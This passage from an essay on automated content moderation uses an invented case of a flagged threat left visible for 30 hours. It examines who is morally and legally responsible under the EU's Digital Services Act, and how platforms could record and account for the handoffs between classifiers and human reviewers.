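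All of these alternatives have drawbacks. With a threshold of 0.7, software would remove some harmless posts, including about 30 in every 100 with exactly that score. More reviewers cost money, and moving threats to the front of the queue makes other posts wait longer. The managers may have had good reasons for some of their choices, but in making them they also decided roughly how long a post like this one would stay up, without needing to see it.

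At Facebook, for example, someone had decided on the rule that sent the first user report of the Christchurch recording through the slower process, but as far as anyone knows, no one decided to delay that particular report.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar argument about automated cars. If the head of a car company puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, people can legitimately blame that person for the decision, even if a crash then comes as a surprise.

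The managers' control has limits. If an unexpected riot had tripled the number of flags that day, even a well-staffed team might have needed 30 hours, and it would be unfair to blame the person who set the staffing. The case would then be closer to that of the lost Mars vehicle. But a surge wouldn't excuse leaving likely calls to violence visible until someone reviewed them, because the managers could have arranged in advance to hide them by default.

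### No single manager chose this outcome

Defenders of the gap can reply that "the managers" is too vague. Suppose a policy manager set the threshold and the default when reviews took two hours. A year later, an operations manager made a small cut to the review team, and a finance director approved it without knowing what happens to posts in the queue. The team was already almost fully busy, so the wait grew to 30 hours. Each can say that their own decision was reasonable and that the harm came from the combination.

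When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to say that any one of them is morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, and Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to software. Moderation involves still more people, because a platform may buy its classifier from one company and hire its reviewers through another.

In the invented case, each manager helped cause the assault, though neither manager's decision was enough by itself. The assault would not have happened if the policy manager had hidden flagged threats, or if the operations manager had kept the wait below nine hours.

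Thompson rejects an excuse the operations manager might give, that anyone else in the job would have made the same cut. Anyone who might have taken the job could give the same excuse, so accepting it would leave nobody responsible for a decision that somebody made.

A better test is what the managers should have known. An operations manager who sees the wait rise from two hours to 30 has good reason to ask what happens to posts in the meantime. A policy manager who chose the default for a two-hour wait should have asked to be told about any large change. The finance director has a stronger excuse, unless the budget proposal mentioned the longer wait.

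Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that people can be responsible for specific, serious mistakes without being responsible for a whole disaster. Perhaps nobody at the platform deserves full blame for the assault, but it should be possible to identify who let the wait grow to 30 hours and who failed to check whether flagged threats could safely stay visible for that long.

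Thompson admits that even after an investigation has given everyone their share of the blame, the total can seem small next to the harm. In this case, two managers failed to ask a question, and a man was badly hurt. Holding the company responsible makes up some of the difference, since a court can fine it or make it pay compensation whether or not it is a moral agent. But if only the company is responsible, its employees are either all to blame or all excused, so a careful manager is treated the same as a careless one.

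Thompson's solution is to make particular people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would monitor how its parts work together and change them or recommend changes. If they failed to act, everyone would know whom to blame. Thompson notes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more people. These people need to be both independent and well informed, but the two requirements can conflict because much of the best information comes from friendly colleagues. On a platform, such a person would check the threshold, the wait and the default state together, and would be told whenever one of them changed.

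Nyholm and Lang argue that the people involved in using opaque medical AI should voluntarily accept some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. A platform could likewise apologise to the injured man and compensate him without waiting to settle each manager's share of the blame. This would help him, but it wouldn't protect the next victim unless the platform also changed how it handles flagged threats.

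The many-hands reply therefore shows that blame can be divided among many people, and that some of the harm may exceed anyone's fair share, but not that nobody is responsible, at least where managers could see the wait growing and left the default as it was.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, people often blame its nearest human operator, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

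One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators wrongly concluded that too much water was flowing. They shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged on the day of the accident.

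The reviewer would be in the same position if the invented case were slightly different. Suppose the post reaches the reviewer at hour 8. The reviewer has 20 seconds, and the screen doesn't show that the address belongs to the man named in the post, so the reviewer takes it for a joke and clears it. Two hours later, the man is assaulted. The reviewer made the last decision and got it wrong, but managers had decided how long the review would last and what the screen would show. An investigation that examined only the reviewer's decision would leave the short review time and the missing information uncorrected.

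In the original case, the reviewer is less exposed to blame because the assault happened 20 hours before the post reached them. But a report that "moderators took 30 hours" could still make reviewers seem slow, even though the review itself took a minute.

Most reviewers are anonymous to the public, unlike the pilots, plant operators and drivers in Elish's examples, who are easy to identify after an accident. Public anger over a moderation failure is therefore more likely to fall on the company. Reviewers can still be blamed inside the company, for instance if a contractor dismisses someone for clearing the post.

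Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps can occur together. If people can't find anyone who deserves the blame, they may become more eager for a scapegoat, a danger Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also mention.

### Four kinds of gap

So far this section has treated responsibility mainly as blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can have its own gap. They add that large organisations can produce such gaps even without software that learns.

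| Kind of gap | What is missing | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Partly present: some managers deserve blame, but perhaps less than the harm seems to call for |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to others | Present if no one involved can explain why the post waited 30 hours in public view |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to the people it serves | Absent in the strict sense, because the platform is a private company |
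| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Clearly present: nobody made sure that the default was still safe when the wait grew |

The threshold, the queue and the staffing explain the long wait, even if nobody can say why the classifier's score was 0.7 rather than 0.8. The reviewer and the designers may each know only one part of this explanation, but a manager with access to all three could explain the wait to the victim. The gap in moral accountability therefore has little to do with how the classifier works internally.

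The gap in active responsibility can take two forms that need different remedies. The policy manager may never have realised that checking the default was part of the job, in which case the platform needs to assign the task. The operations manager may have known that the longer wait was dangerous but had no money to prevent it, a problem that clearer job descriptions wouldn't solve.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the general concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Both terms seem to fit the invented case, because outsiders may be unable to find out who was responsible, and the reviewers best placed to recognise a dangerous post can't control how long it waits.

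### Moral responsibility and legal liability

Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or face a penalty. It often follows moral blame, but not always. A law can make a careful company pay for every injury its product causes, or shield a company that behaved badly. In the United States, for example, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from claims over what their users post, even if the platform knew about the post. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently confuse liability with moral blame, and that a narrow focus on who must pay overlooks other useful parts of responsibility.

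In the EU, Article 6 of the DSA could defeat the injured man's claim. It exempts a hosting company from liability for illegal content that its users store, as long as the company has no "actual knowledge" of it. For damages claims, the company must also be unaware of facts or circumstances that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps the exemption only if it acts quickly to remove the content or block access to it.

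Losing the exemption doesn't make the platform liable. The man would still need a basis for his claim in national law, and he would usually have to show that the platform's failure contributed to his injuries. The managers' moral responsibility doesn't depend on whether he succeeds.

### Whether an automatic flag counts as knowledge

The DSA doesn't specify whether a classifier's flag gives a platform knowledge of a post. If it does, the platform had known about the post for ten hours when the assault happened. If knowledge requires a person to see the post, the platform learned of it only 20 hours after the assault, and the exemption would probably protect it.

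Several parts of the law favour the platform. Under Article 7 of the DSA, a company doesn't lose the exemption solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with due care. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about YouTube that knowledge must relate to specific illegal content, and that using software to look for copyright violations doesn't by itself give a platform knowledge of what users upload. The case concerned the earlier Directive on electronic commerce, but the DSA took over the exemption almost unchanged.

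A score of 0.7 is also weak evidence that a post is illegal. It estimates how likely the post is to break the platform's own rule, which may prohibit plenty of lawful speech. Even if the rule and the law prohibited the same posts, about three in ten posts with this score would be lawful.

Other parts of the law favour the victim. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a host can lose the exemption if it is aware of facts from which a "diligent economic operator" should have identified the illegality. These include facts the host uncovers through its own investigations and facts it learns from others. Under the DSA's recitals, a host's own investigations can also give it knowledge. The legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy pointed out in 2021, when the DSA was still a draft, that its protection for voluntary checks was therefore limited. A host would not lose the exemption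 merely for looking for illegal content, but it could still lose it over what it found.

Under Article 16 of the DSA, a notice gives a platform knowledge of illegal content if it would allow a diligent company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The test depends on what the notice contains, and the article doesn't say that an employee must have read it. If an unread notice can give a platform knowledge, it seems odd that the output of the platform's own software never could. However, a software score, unlike a notice, doesn't include reasons for thinking the content illegal.

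A score of 0.7 probably isn't actual knowledge. The man has a better argument under the awareness test, because a diligent company would have read a likely call to violence long before hour 10. But the test depends on what a diligent company would have concluded from facts it was aware of, and the platform can say it wasn't aware of the post's contents until someone read them. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have decided this point for classifier scores.

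It is easier to argue that a platform knows about illegal content when its software finds an exact copy of something a person has already judged illegal. The platform already knows that the material is illegal, and the match shows where the copy is. The main uncertainty is whether the new context, such as a news report, makes the copy lawful.

It would be better to treat a platform as aware of a flagged post once a diligent company would have reviewed it, with less time allowed for likely threats than for minor offences. If every flag counted as knowledge, platforms would have a reason to remove everything their software flagged, or to run fewer checks. Waiting until a person opened the post would let a platform delay its legal knowledge by leaving its queue unread. Courts could perhaps reach this standard through the *L'Oréal* test, though they would have to read "aware" generously.

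Two other duties in the DSA fit the case better than Article 6. Article 18 requires a hosting company to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A score of 0.7 for incitement is much closer to suspicion than to knowledge of illegality, although the platform could again dispute that it was "aware". Articles 34 and 35, which apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, require them to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, which can include changing how moderation works. A regulator could therefore object to a 30-hour wait for likely threats without proving that anyone knew about this post.

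### Knowledge from reports and from flags

In reactive moderation, a report can clearly establish when the platform knew about a post. Suppose a friend of the victim reports the post at hour 2, with a link and an explanation of why it is illegal. Because the call to violence is obvious, the platform probably has knowledge of it as soon as it receives the report. It then has about seven hours to prevent the assault. Even without a fixed deadline, a court could well decide that this was too long to leave up a call to violence with a home address.

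Not every report has this effect. A user who only picks "violence" from a menu may not have given the explanation that Article 16 expects, and the platform could argue that it received too little information to recognise a crime.

In proactive moderation, the platform's software flags a post before anyone reports it. In the invented case it did so two hours before the friend's report, so the platform had more time to act, which matters morally. But the man's legal position is stronger if the friend sends a report, because the friend can usually prove when they sent it, while the man may never learn that the software flagged the post.

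A platform without a classifier is in a somewhat better legal position, since it has no warning to ignore and Article 8 of the DSA rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post. Morally, this is a poor excuse, because managers who decide not to look for threats also affect how long those threats stay up. A post that nobody flags or reports may stay up for much longer than 30 hours. A platform that finds many threats and reviews most of them within an hour does more for potential victims than one that waits for reports, even if it deserves blame for the few it leaves too long.

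A post can also receive both kinds of warning. If users are three times as likely to report a post that breaks the rule as one that doesn't, the friend's report raises the probability of a violation from 70 to about 88 percent, still below the removal threshold of 90 percent. The platform would have a dated notice as well as its own flag, but the post would remain visible until hour 30 unless someone had arranged for reviewers to see reported threats first.

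## Whether such a system can be fully accounted for

In the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, an actor giving an account must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that "can pose questions and pass judgement", and the actor may face consequences (quoted in Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). The forum might be a court, a regulator or a parliament. Publishing data is therefore only part of giving an account, because a platform can publish billions of records without having to answer questions about them.

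### Three demands

People who ask a platform to account for its moderation may want quite different things, as in the case of the invented post that gave a man's home address, urged readers to attack him, and stayed visible for 30 hours with a score of 0.7.

- A record of the decision would show when the user posted it, how the software scored it, and when a reviewer opened and removed it.
- Reasons for the decision would explain why the software passed the post to a person, and why the reviewer found that it broke the rule.
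- A justification of the whole system would explain why a removal threshold of 0.9, a visible default and a 30-hour wait were acceptable, given the alternatives.

A platform can meet one of these demands and fail the others. For example, it may have a perfect record of a 30-hour wait but no justification for the delay. A platform with excellent statistics may still be unable to tell a user why it removed a joke.

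A useful standard for a full account is that the platform can give a true and specific answer to any question about its conduct that a forum has good reason to ask. This is more useful than requiring a complete history of everything the platform did and failed to do, which no institution could supply.

### The argument against a full account

The case that moderation can't meet even this standard goes as follows:

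1. A full account must cover what the platform failed to do as well as what it did.
2. A post that nobody flags leaves no decision to record.
3. A classifier score isn't a reason, and reviewers seldom record theirs.
4. Models, rules and thresholds change between the flag and the review, so nobody can reconstruct the decision later.
5. So no full account is possible.

### Posts that nobody flagged

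An account of the system must cover omissions, since managers can be responsible for leaving a dangerous post up. But the DSA's database contains only restrictions. If a platform stopped looking for threats, it would file fewer statements of reasons, and a careless reader could mistake that for an improvement.

A platform can account for the rule-breaking posts it missed without explaining each one, by checking a random sample and estimating the total. Suppose a platform has 100 million unflagged posts, and reviewers check 10,000 of them at random and find 30 that break the rules. The estimate for the whole platform is 300,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 200,000 to 430,000. At 30 seconds a post, the check takes about 83 hours of work. Facebook and YouTube have published estimates of this kind for years, though they measure the share of views that go to violating material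 rather than the share of posts.

Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort such an estimate. If reviewers mark one harmless post in 200 as a violation, they will add about 50 false violations to the 30 real ones. Rereading those 80 posts more carefully would catch most of the errors and take little work.

Rare harms are a more serious problem. If only 100 of the 100 million posts are calls to violence, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none. The platform can do better by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Each violation it finds then counts as 1/π posts, where π is the chance that the sample would include that post:

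estimated total = sum of 1/π over the violations found

Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged posts have fairly high scores, and 60 of the 100 threats are among them. A sample of 10,000 from this group should contain about six threats, each representing ten in the group. The estimated total would then be 60, which is correct, but the confidence interval would run from about 22 to 131. The 40 threats with low scores would still be nearly impossible to find by sampling. Sampling therefore measures common omissions well and very rare ones badly.

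The premise that unflagged posts leave no decision to record is also only partly true. If a classifier scores every upload, the software has applied a threshold to each post, and the platform can store the score and the threshold. Bluesky's missed images had such scores. But no record can contain anyone's reasons for leaving such a post up, because nobody considered it. The platform could still explain the omission by telling a victim that the post scored 0.2, that nobody reported it, and that the software misses an estimated four in ten such threats, though the victim may find this a poor answer.

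### Scores and reasons

A score doesn't identify the words or images that break a rule. A platform can still justify a policy of removing high-scoring posts if, for example, human reviewers found violations in 97 percent of the posts they checked with scores above 0.9. That is probably enough of a reason to give someone whose spam link was removed, but a journalist whose report was removed wants to know what was wrong with it, which can't be learned from statistics about other posts.

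Reviewers could record their reasons by selecting part of the rule and marking the words that break it. This takes time, which lengthens the queue. In the earlier example of a team that could review 100 posts an hour and received 90, the average time to a decision was six minutes. If recording reasons made each review 5 percent longer, that average would rise to about eleven and a half minutes. A platform could reduce this delay by requiring detailed reasons only for appeals and for judgements that matching software will copy.

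At present, platforms seldom give specific reasons. Brandes examined 25 real statements from the DSA's database, each from a different platform, and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements, with Brandes checking the grades. One platform did give a clear reason, saying it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use. A reason like that takes only one sentence, so the lack of specific reasons elsewhere probably reflects platforms' choices more than any inability to give them.

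A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for every post it judges, but the paragraph may not describe what actually produced the decision. American courts have long dealt with a similar problem in government agencies. Brandes explains that they judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and treat later reasons with suspicion. A platform could apply the same principle by storing the model's explanation with the decision, instead of generating one when the user complains. That would stop the platform from inventing better reasons afterwards, but it wouldn't show that the original reasons were genuine.

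### Models and rules that change

Suppose version 12 of a classifier scores a post at 0.72 on Monday, just above the 0.7 threshold for review. When a reviewer opens the post on Wednesday, the platform is running version 13, which would score it at 0.61. An auditor who ran the post through the current software would wrongly conclude that it should never have reached the queue.

A versioned log prevents this mistake. The platform stores the versions of the model, rule and threshold with each flag, and it keeps copies of old versions. To repeat the decision, an auditor also needs the post and its surroundings as they were on Monday. Repeating it may be impossible because users edit posts and delete replies, data protection law limits how long a platform can keep personal data, and an outside supplier may retire its model. Under Brandes's standard, a record can still be good if nobody can repeat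 the decision, as long as it identifies which parts are unrepeatable and why.

Logging the version of the rule applied to each post would also explain outcomes that look arbitrary. When Meta opened its exception for hostage videos to all users, the change covered only new posts, so two people who had shared the same video a day apart could get opposite results.

So changing software is an obstacle only for platforms that don't keep versions. Without the premise about software changes, the argument supports only the much narrower conclusion that a platform can't give individual reasons for omissions nobody considered and can't count very rare ones precisely.

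### Accuracy is a separate question

The claim that such a system can't be fully accounted for is often confused with the claim that moderation can't be perfectly accurate. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin wrote in 2023 that perfectly accurate moderation is "not only technically out of reach but intrinsically impossible". One reason to think so is that people disagree about what many rules mean, so for some posts there is no decision that everyone would accept as correct.

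Even if Griffin is right, a platform can account for its mistakes. If it wrongly removes 3 percent of the posts it acts on, it can publish its error rate for each language, explain why it tolerates that rate and correct the mistakes that users appeal. Conversely, a platform that never made a mistake but kept no records couldn't show that its decisions were right.

Brandes constructed an example of a decision that is wrong but well recorded. Software takes a rule for changes made after a clinical trial began and applies it to a change made before the trial began. The record contains the rule, the date of the change and the date the trial began, so a reader can find the error from the record alone.

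In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, McSherry (2026) accepts that perfect moderation at scale is impossible but argues that powerful platforms must still try to get reasonably close. A forum can't tell how close they are without an account of their errors. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta showed that algorithms meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. Meta had evidently been able to measure this error, but the public learned of it through the leak.

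### Judging single decisions or the whole system

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that seeing inside a system doesn't guarantee understanding it or being able to change it. An organisation can disclose so much that the important parts get lost, and disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. They recommended looking across the whole arrangement of people and software. Their argument is a good objection to treating publication as an account, and it fits Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires a forum with some power. It doesn't show that a forum with both data and power would fail.

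In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Evelyn Douek criticised the habit of treating moderation as a series of individual rulings with appeals. Douek argued that the most important choices come earlier, when a company designs its rules, software and staffing, and that correcting a few posts reveals little about them. Douek wants regulators to examine those choices, for example by requiring platforms to publish moderation plans and report on how they carried them out. The invented assault example supports this view, because an appeal against any single decision would not have revealed that the wait had grown from two to 30 hours.

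The case for explaining individual decisions and allowing appeals is that people are entitled to an answer about their own posts and often know something the platform doesn't. HIIG's *Blackbox Breakout* (2020), a policy paper from a Berlin research institute, recommended that users be able to appeal any decision, demand human review of automated ones and get legitimate posts back quickly. System-wide averages can also hide the fact that the software treats a group badly. But appeals rarely help the victim of a post that nobody flagged.

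The two approaches depend on each other, because a regulator can't judge a system without examining some individual decisions, and one user's successful appeal helps others only if the platform corrects the cause of the error. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh suggest a way to connect them in their work on reviewability, which Brandes summarises. They divide automated decision-making into stages (commissioning, building the model, making decisions and investigating them) and ask what an organisation should record at each. An investigator could then trace a bad removal back to the training data or the purchase of the classifier. They leave others to decide the format of the records.

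York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, also combine the two. Their post for EFF makes eight recommendations, six of which are for companies:

- use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them
- be open about when and how automation contributes to decisions
- audit automated systems regularly for bias, especially in neglected languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones
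- let users appeal and explain the context, with prompt decisions by people
- assess the effect of moderation on human rights and publish the results
- check outside suppliers against the same principles

The other two are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation, openly or in effect, and should not dictate technical choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. Very short deadlines could conflict with the first of these. The list covers openness, audits and remedies well, but it doesn't explicitly include estimating the harm that platforms fail to find or logging what happens between a flag and a review. EFF argued in 2020 that the automation that platforms adopted during the pandemic should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In July 2026, it said that this automation had become permanent and that many of the safeguards had yet to arrive.

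### What the DSA's database allows

Two fields in the DSA's database are directly relevant to handoffs, one showing whether software detected the post and the other whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) examined all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the first 100 days, starting in September 2023.

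| Platform | Most common combination | Share of its statements |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Automated detection, fully automated decision | 92% |
| Facebook | Automated detection, partially automated decision | 99% |
| Instagram | Automated detection, partially automated decision | 93% |
| Pinterest | Manual detection, partially automated decision | 98% |
| LinkedIn | Automated detection, manual decision | 64% |
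| YouTube | Automated detection, manual decision | 51% |
| Snapchat | No automation | 74% |
| X | No automation | 100% |

The word "partially" leaves out most of what a reader would want to know, since it could describe a reviewer confirming a score or software copying a reviewer's earlier judgement. Meta may have used it for removals with no person involved. According to its transparency report, about 94 percent of removals on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram were automated in mid-2023, yet none of its statements in the database described a decision as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues note that the two sources agree only if one ignores the difference between partial and full automation.

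X's entries are harder to believe. The company reported that people made every decision, always on the day of the post, and that 99.8 percent of the material was synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. But *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that X's transparency reports did mention automation. Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers" before that official role existed in the EU, apparently because it had its own programme with the same name.

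The database also can't show how long a post waited for a reviewer, because it doesn't record the date of detection. Because it records dates but not times of day, a removal after ten seconds can look the same as one after ten hours.

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the database could show a regulator if platforms had changed their moderation around the European elections of June 2024. They analysed 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms between March and October. Platforms had described special election measures in their risk assessments, but the researchers found no meaningful change in the number or speed of restrictions.

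The researchers couldn't tell whether the platforms had done little or the database didn't show what they had done. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. On average, platforms put 41 percent of their restrictions in a catch-all category, "scope of platform service", almost the same share as a year earlier. On one day in May, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements that dated the restriction before the post. These were only about 0.1 percent of its statements that day, but a simple automatic check would have caught them. X still reported no delay and said that 99 percent of its decisions were manual.

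Better database entries could make changes in moderation easier to trace. In September 2024 LinkedIn's restrictions jumped. Tessa and colleagues could trace the jump to misinformation in comments posted about 45 days earlier because LinkedIn had used the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. However, they describe the database as a whole as "formal" rather than "actionable" transparency. The European Commission opened proceedings against Facebook, Instagram and X over risks to civic discourse and elections, but the shortcomings that prompted those proceedings were not visible in the database.

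Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, blame the database's design as well as the platforms. They examined how the database collects and releases data, and ran exploratory analyses on 3.52 billion statements from 20 months. They conclude that it falls short of all three of its objectives (transparency, scrutiny of decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content) and that the EU should reconsider the objectives themselves. *Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of 439 million statements, found the same inconsistencies but suggests that the database may let more people take part in governing platforms. It also found a strong correlation between automation and speed, though the correlation depends partly on automation fields that platforms fill in differently.

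### Independent audits

The DSA gives auditors much more access than it gives the public. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. If the result isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change or why it won't. Platforms must also publish the audit report, though they can leave out confidential information.

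Auditing is closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than a database is, because auditors can ask questions and the Commission can impose fines. An auditor could sample unflagged posts, compare the queue's log with the statements of reasons, and find out what Meta means by "partially". But auditors measure compliance with the law, which doesn't specify how many threats a platform may miss or how long a flagged one may wait, so an auditor could confirm that a platform follows its procedures without saying whether a 30-hour wait is acceptable. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, although the DSA limits other business between them and forbids fees that depend on the result.

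Experts remain unimpressed by the wider set of reports that the DSA requires. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) reported that 30 specialists at a workshop in October 2025 had reached a preliminary view that the law was failing to deliver the transparency it promised.

### How far Bluesky's openness reaches

Bluesky's public stream contains less about each decision than the DSA's database does. A label shows which service applied it, to which post and when, and whether it withdraws an earlier label. It has no field for a score, a report, the reviewer's reasons or the use of automation. Yet outsiders have learned more from the stream than from the database, because each label has an exact time and points to the post itself.

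That allowed Singh and colleagues to check the labels and estimate how many harmful posts Bluesky had missed. Nobody can do either with the DSA's database, because its statements don't link to the content. A record's usefulness depends heavily on whether outsiders can compare it with something the platform didn't write.

This kind of openness doesn't extend to the handoff, because the stream doesn't include the report histories in Ozone, Bluesky's moderation tool. Such openness also doesn't oblige anyone at Bluesky to answer questions.

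Other platforms couldn't simply copy this model, because a public link to the post with the man's home address would spread the address further. The DSA instead gives approved researchers access to data that the public can't see. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, argue that this access must cover how a whole platform operates and not just what individual users do. For moderation, that access would have to include the queue.

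### A log entry for one handoff

Under Brandes's test, a reader of such a record should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it as far as possible and challenge it. Brandes breaks this test down into ten questions. The DSA's database has fields that fully answer four of them: what material the platform considered, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. It partly answers two more. It doesn't answer the other four: why the case was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, and how to challenge it, although the notice to the affected user must explain this last point. For a handoff, the failure to record why the case was unsettled is a serious gap, because that is the reason the software passed the post to a person.

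Applied to the invented post, the ten questions and the problems of delay suggest an entry like this:

| Item | Entry | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A stored copy of the post and the context on the reviewer's screen | Someone else can judge the same material |
| Times | Post: 3 March, 12:00:00. Flag: 12:00:04. Review: 4 March, 18:00. Removal: 18:01 | Separating detection time from decision time |
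| Trigger | Classifier version 12, score 0.70 for incitement; no user reports | Establishing what the platform had noticed, and when |
| Reason for the handoff | Score between 0.50 (review) and 0.90 (removal) | Explaining why software didn't decide alone |
| Default state | Visible, on the policy manager's instructions | Finding the person who chose it |
| Queue | Oldest first, about 3,000 posts ahead | Explaining the 30 hours |
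| Audience | 8,400 views before removal | Estimating the exposure |
| Review | Threat team; score hidden; 60 seconds; power to remove | Checking whether the review was meaningful |
| Decision | Removal under version 8 of the incitement rule, with the relevant words marked | Giving the author something specific to contest |
| Limits | No finding of illegality; doesn't cover news reports that quote the post | Stopping software from copying the judgement too widely |
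| Repetition | Classifier 12 in the archive for two years; the reviewer's judgement not repeatable | Telling an auditor what can be tested again |
| Challenge | Appeal open to the author for six months | Showing where an objection goes |

Software can fill in everything in an entry except the reviewer's reasons and the limits of the judgement, so most of the record takes reviewers no time. At two kilobytes per entry, ten million daily handoffs would need 20 gigabytes of storage a day. Privacy is a bigger concern than reviewers' time or storage. The person who posted the content could see the decision and how to appeal, while only auditors, regulators and courts could see the full entry, including thresholds that spammers could exploit.

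A decision record can pass a format check and still be blank or false. Brandes showed that one format accepted an entry in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank. A stricter check caught the blanks, but no check could detect a false record that hid a disagreement between the people who made the decision. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records, in one case changing them in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

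Outside checks can make it harder for a platform to alter or omit records. The platform could send a regulator a daily hash of its log, so that the regulator could detect any later change. Auditors could also compare the number of posts that software sent to the queue with the number that came out. If software flagged 1,000 posts, reviewers decided 600 and 300 are still waiting, the platform has to explain what happened to the other 100.

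Neither check would reveal a report that never entered the log. A regulator could test for such omissions by submitting its own reports and checking whether they appear in the log. If a platform leaves out 5 percent of reports at random, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of 60 test reports will be missing, provided the platform can't recognise them as tests.
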